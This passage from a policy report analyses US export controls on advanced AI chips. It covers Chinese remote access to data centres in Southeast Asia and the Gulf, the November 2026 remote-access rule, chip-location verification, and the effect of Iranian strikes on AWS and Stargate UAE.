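At $50,000 per chip, including servers, $12 billion would buy 240,000 chips. That would equal 240,000 H100s if all the chips were H100s, or about 600,000 if all were Blackwells, which is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China. Nobody has shown publicly how many of the chips went to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that officials also suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access. Many of the chips may therefore have served Chinese customers without leaving Southeast Asia.

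### Chinese companies as tenants

Remote access was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover rented computing or remote use of software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of Blackwell chips in Jakarta even though it was not allowed to buy them.

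Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Many were unsure whether this still applied after Washington stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not confirm that it did until 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), and it let legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they already had. Some subsidiaries may have stockpiled chips during that year of uncertainty.

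The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres. That newspaper and the Wall Street Journal have also described three specific arrangements:

| Chinese customer | Location | Nvidia chips | H100-equivalents (8-bit speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Jakarta | About 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Tencent | Osaka | About 15,000 | 34,000 |
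| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 (planned) | 82,000 |

Together they come to about 122,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. These are only the arrangements that reporters found, and one was still a plan, so the figure is a poor guide to the total. But remote access could plausibly rival smuggling in scale, and the Japanese contract shows that it also happens in countries that Washington trusts. The best-documented cases are all in Asia. The Gulf had few advanced chips to rent until recently, so its better record is weak evidence so far.

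The United States can cut off access to rented chips more easily than it can recover smuggled ones, because it can put pressure on the owner. Cutting off access works against a customer who uses the chips to run a service, but a customer who uses them to train a model can copy the weights to China within hours, and losing access afterwards won't undo the training.

### Theft of models and know-how

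Stolen weights would give China a trained model without the computing power needed to train it. The formula for the American lead counts only chips, so it leaves out such theft. American companies that run their best models in Abu Dhabi have to store the weights there, and even a model the size of Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive.

The risk of theft in the Gulf is hard to estimate because the best-known case happened in California. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets from the company there for the benefit of China. Keeping data centres in America would not have stopped him. But each additional site means more staff, contractors and visitors to check, and local intelligence services have more power to compel people on their own territory.

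### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, three days after officials made it public. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the seller knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The data centre can be anywhere, including in the UAE. Officials will decide on applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

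"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, using about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that calculate as fast as an H100. A company with 760 H100s could repeat that run in about five months. The limit therefore allows a company to train a capable older model, but not anything near the frontier of late 2026. It applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, so smaller rentals from unconnected operators might escape it.

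The rule also requires an operator that imported its chips for local customers to get a licence before it starts providing that much computing to Chinese customers. Data centres that already provide it have until mid-February 2027 to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals, which may end up in court.

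Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. Under American export law, a seller that ignores strong warning signs can be treated as knowing what they point to. This makes it riskier for sellers not to ask questions, but a customer with false papers can still deceive them.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show people, are exempt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) explains that the computing must serve only that purpose and that companies must file reports. This could be a large gap, because recommendations are central to ByteDance's business and the same chips can train a language model, which would be hard to detect unless someone monitored the work.

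The rule pays much less attention to theft. It even removed the Diffusion Rule's export classification for model weights.

### Five countries and the UAE

The rule's new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil came four months after Washington had eased its controls on the UAE.

| | The five countries | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for local companies | Licence needed, decided case by case | No licence for approved buyers |
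| Chips for American companies | No licence if the exporter files reports | No licence for eight named companies |
| Large-scale computing for Chinese companies | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Washington's stated reason | "Higher-than-normal risk of diversion" | Effective export controls |

The stated reasons don't fully explain the difference. The Commerce Department pointed to the officer it keeps in the UAE, but it has long had one in Singapore too, and Singaporean police helped inspect Megaspeed. Malaysia has required permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025. American officials also worried for years that restricted goods were passing through the UAE to Russia and Iran.

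The kinds of buyers involved are a better justification for the distinction. Southeast Asia has many resellers and cloud companies, some with Chinese owners or customers, and most of the known smuggling routes run through it. The Emirati list has few buyers, all well known to Washington. G42's orders might therefore be safer than those of an obscure company in Johor, but that doesn't explain why a reputable Singaporean bank needs a licence and an Emirati ministry does not. Political ties probably mattered as well.

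The November rule restores some of the control over the UAE that Washington gave up in July. G42 can import chips without a licence but needs one to use them to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five, so the UAE could lose its advantage if chips went missing there.

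### Safeguards in the Gulf deals

The Gulf deals rely on American operators, checks on customers and audits. Officials and companies are also considering technology that verifies where chips are.

American operators are probably the strongest of these safeguards against diversion. Microsoft has far more to lose from a smuggling scandal than it could earn from smuggling, and it controls access to the machines. But American ownership alone is not enough, since prosecutors accuse a co-founder of an American server company of organising the largest known smuggling scheme. Before November, it also did little to prevent remote access by Chinese customers, because renting computing power to them was usually legal.

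Companies' checks on their customers have a worse record. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records. In October 2025 Nvidia said it had made its own inquiry and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. It may be right about most of them, but companies are poorly placed to judge customers they profit from.

Audits can fail when auditors know too little about the equipment they inspect. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators showed inspectors thousands of non-working replicas in place of the real servers. Counting boxes would not reveal the swap, but connecting to the machines and checking their identities probably would. Staffing is another weakness, as a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025.

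Location verification would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key so that another machine can't answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server, in kilometres, is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t

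If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. That rules out China but not southern Iran. A chip in Beijing, almost 6,000 kilometres away, would need about 60 milliseconds. A slow reply alone doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since ordinary network delays can cause one, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

Location verification has had little testing against determined smugglers. Nvidia announced location software in late 2025, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler has no reason to. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would make location verification compulsory. That requirement might reduce sales to governments that already fear hidden controls in American chips. Even a perfect system would reveal only where a chip is, so it couldn't detect a Chinese customer renting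 a chip in Abu Dhabi.

### Whether large data centres are easier to monitor

Supporters of the Gulf deals reply that the smuggling cases mostly involve resellers and small data centres, whereas everyone can see a giant campus. David Sacks argued in 2025 that the newest servers are so big and heavy that an inspector could count them.

This argument is convincing for diversion. Nvidia puts 72 GB300s in a liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a tonne, so the 35,000 chips licensed for G42 in 2025 would fill about 490 racks. Diverting 4 percent of the chips, or 1,400, would mean removing about 20 racks without the operator, the auditors or the electricity company noticing. G42 would also risk losing access to hundreds of thousands of future chips for the resale value of those 1,400.

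Megaspeed is a counterexample, because a company with $12 billion of deals is not a small reseller. Its size may even have made Nvidia less willing to question it. A campus is easier to monitor because its chips stay in one known place under an operator accountable to the US government.

The reply is much weaker for remote access, because the chips and the electricity bill look the same whether the customer is in Dubai or Shanghai. Two hundred GB300s, enough to reach the new rule's threshold, would be less than 1 percent of G42's licensed chips. To find out who was using them, American officials would need customer records and logs of what the machines were doing. The July exemption removed the licence conditions they could have used to demand these from G42, so they may struggle to enforce the November rule in the UAE.

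## How war changes the value of data centres abroad

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. By 1 March, Iran had damaged three Amazon data centres. Supporters and critics of the Gulf deals mostly overlook this risk and assume that a data centre in Abu Dhabi will keep running.

### The attacks on Amazon

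Drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another came down near a third, in Bahrain. For the first day AWS said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service whose website went offline. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS then confirmed the drone strikes and reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from fire suppression. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supports the American military. The military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

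AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The UAE region has three, and the strikes disabled two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard backup plans failed because they assume that only one zone will go down. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working. Ars Technica reported that the ride-hailing company Careem recovered by moving its systems to another region overnight, and that AWS had waived $150 million in charges by early May.

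Repairs were slow, and the attacks continued. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March (Capacity, *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity*, 2026). At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centres, Just Security reported. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. By then the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to Haranas's *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

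These were ordinary cloud data centres, not AI campuses, where the chips would be harder to replace than the data.

The outage also exposed a conflict for governments that want local control of their data. Storing data at home makes it harder for a foreign government to reach, but most AWS customers recovered because they could restore their systems in another country. Estonia deals with this by keeping backups in a Luxembourg data centre that has diplomatic protection. A Gulf government could do the same, though it would need to trust the host country.

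### The threat to Stargate UAE

About a month after the first strikes, Iran named American companies that it considered military targets. Clancy and Naugle list Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among them, alongside defence contractors such as Boeing. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The video included a map of the site captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight".

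Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran also targeted. Iran had not carried out the threat when Clancy and Naugle wrote in June, and there is no sign that it has since.

A campus like this is an attractive target because it is expensive and hard to hide. At $50,000 per chip, including servers, a single rack of 72 GB300s is worth $3.6 million, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars. A drone could also stop the racks from running by hitting their power or cooling equipment.

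The UAE plans to spread the campus over several sites in response to this danger. According to the Reuters report, the first phase will probably stay where it is, with extra protection, and officials are considering building some later sites underground. They may put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

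Dispersal limits what one attack can destroy, but it leaves more sites to defend. Spreading the chips across sites also makes the network less suitable for the largest training runs. If the UAE goes ahead with dispersal, the war will have pushed it further towards running models that are already trained.

### Carnegie's war scenarios

Phillips-Robins and colleagues added the war to their model of a 100-megawatt data centre. In the peacetime version, the UAE was 3.5 percent ahead of the United States.

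| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American data centre | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged war, the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. The researchers call both results highly uncertain because good data on the war's effects are scarce.

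Their other figures allow a rough breakdown of the short-war result. A data centre worth about $10 billion loses about $520 million when its value falls from 3.5 percent above the American value to 1.7 percent below it. At the American rate of $550 million a year, a six-month delay accounts for about $275 million of that loss. If the data centre costs $4 billion to build and a fifth of that goes to construction and other non-computing costs, a 10 percent rise in those costs adds $80 million. Insurance would cost $20 million a year, or about $170 million over twelve years after discounting.

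Insurance makes up about a third of the loss, and the owner may have to keep paying for it long after construction ends. This helps explain why an 18-month delay alone leaves the UAE fourth in the model, while a 12-month delay combined with higher costs leaves it sixth.

Insurance prices rose far more than either scenario assumes. Many commercial policies exclude war. One estimate cited by the researchers put the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf at $5 million after the fighting began, nineteen times the earlier price. At that rate, insuring the $4 billion data centre would cost $200 million a year, about one month of its sales. The scenarios are realistic only if prices fall sharply or owners insure a small part of their property. The Emirati government could also cover the losses itself, which would be a large subsidy for its American tenants.

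### Construction and new commitments

The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle materials for Emirati data centres, and made it harder to attract skilled workers. Just Security cites a report that about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with over 90 percent in Israel. Specialists who came from abroad can leave more easily than those with lifelong family and career ties to the country.

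Even so, construction at the Abu Dhabi campus continued. Its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, and in December engineers were commissioning the two finished buildings while G42 prepared for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Any delay to this part of the project therefore looks closer to the short-war scenario than to the prolonged one. But work began before the war, so its progress is weak evidence of whether companies would start a similar project now.

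The evidence on new commitments is mixed. Qatar agreed its chip deal with Washington in November, but permission to buy chips doesn't oblige anyone to install them. Amazon has said it is replacing its damaged infrastructure in Bahrain and the UAE, but not how much it will rebuild. The amount it rebuilds will be a better test of confidence than Qatar's deal, because Amazon has already suffered losses there and can build elsewhere.

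### What the danger costs the United States

The formula for the American lead over China left out the risk of war. With no leaks, the preliminary UAE terms slightly increased the lead, because American companies would use up to 80 percent of the exported chips and give up roughly 75 percent at home. That gain disappears if war keeps more than one in sixteen of their Gulf chips idle on average, since

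0.8 × 15/16 = 0.75

A war that shut down two-thirds of the companies' Gulf capacity for six months, once every five years, would idle 6.7 percent of it on average, slightly more than one in sixteen. But the result depends heavily on how many of the chips would otherwise have gone to American sites. If only half would have, the companies could lose more than a third of their Gulf capacity and still have more computing capacity than if they had not built there.

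The UAE buys its own air defences, many of them from American companies, so defending the data centre campus there would partly be another American export. But Emirati and American forces need many of the same interceptors, and factories can't quickly make more during a war, so using interceptors to guard data centres would leave fewer for air bases and cities.

### Whether data centres commit Washington to the Gulf's defence

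Gulf governments could gain from this exposure if it gave the United States a stronger reason to protect them. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written before the strikes, predicted that computing power would "bind Washington to the Gulf" more tightly than American policy reflected.

Thomas Schelling described a similar mechanism in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The American garrison in West Berlin was too small to stop a Soviet attack, but it served as a tripwire because an attack would have killed American soldiers, which Washington could hardly have ignored. In theory, a data centre full of American chips could serve the same purpose.

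Data centres would probably give Washington only a weak reason to defend the countries that host them. They employ few people, and their owners can move much of the work elsewhere. The 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities is a discouraging precedent for the Gulf. It disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's production, which mattered far more to the world economy than Gulf computing does today. Washington blamed Iran and sent troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but did not strike Iran in return.

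The attacks on Amazon can't show whether data centres would draw the United States into a war, because it was already fighting one. A Gulf state also doesn't need data centres to get an American promise of protection. President Trump gave Qatar such a promise by executive order in October 2025, more than a year before its chip deal. Qatar already hosted the largest American air base in the region.

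Closer ties can also make a host less safe. In 1984 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that allies fear both abandonment, in which a partner deserts them, and entrapment, in which it drags them into its own war. Some observers thought the Gulf states wanted AI deals partly to avoid abandonment. In 2026 the Gulf states faced entrapment instead, when Iran attacked them over a war that the United States and Israel had started. The United States risks entrapment too, since the more American companies own in the Gulf, the harder it will be for Washington to stay out of the next conflict there.

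### The UAE's reward in July

The best evidence that shared danger tightened US-UAE relations is Washington's decision in July 2026 to let approved Emirati buyers import advanced chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the UAE's new status by its defence partnership and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury". Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that, in the published rule, the bureau credited the UAE with a "key role" in that operation.

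Wartime support was probably one of several reasons the UAE won access to US AI chips. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), and the rule also cited trade and investment. Israel fought alongside the United States, yet Semafor noted that it did not have the same status, so helping in the war was not enough by itself.

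The decision is also evidence that a state can gain access to chips by providing military help. It is much weaker evidence that hosting chips brings a state military help, because the bureau promised easier exports in its announcement but did not mention defending Emirati data centres.

### Taiwan and other exposed sites

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the Gulf to the region the United States has been trying to depend on less for chips. They argue that Washington, having spent heavily under the CHIPS and Science Act to bring chipmaking home, should not now move its data centres to another "danger zone".

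Losing Taiwan's chip factories would be far worse than losing data centres in the Gulf, though of the two, only the Gulf has been attacked so far. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could hold about 100,000 GB300s, or 1.5 percent of the 6.75 million chips that McGuire expected Nvidia to produce in 2026. A company that lost an Emirati data centre could order replacement chips and wait for them, but after a war over Taiwan there might be almost none to buy for years.

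Such a war would also make chips in the Gulf more valuable, because they are thousands of kilometres from the likely fighting and would be hard to replace. The hosts would gain leverage over the American companies that used them. Washington would lose much of its own leverage, because threatening to withhold new chips would have little effect if TSMC wasn't making any.

Data centres in allied countries are not completely safe either. South Korea is within range of North Korean missiles, and Finland has a long border with Russia. Undersea cables are vulnerable in many places. CSIS reports that damage to four cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. But South Korea and Finland are American treaty allies, which gives them a stronger deterrent than the UAE has.

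Taiwan's experience should worry Gulf governments that hope American dependence on their data centres will protect them. Taiwan's chip industry is often called a "silicon shield", on the theory that the United States relies on it too much to let China take the island. The United States has continued to arm Taiwan, but it has also paid TSMC to build factories in Arizona. If American AI companies came to rely on data centres in Abu Dhabi, Congress might well pay them to build replacements at home.
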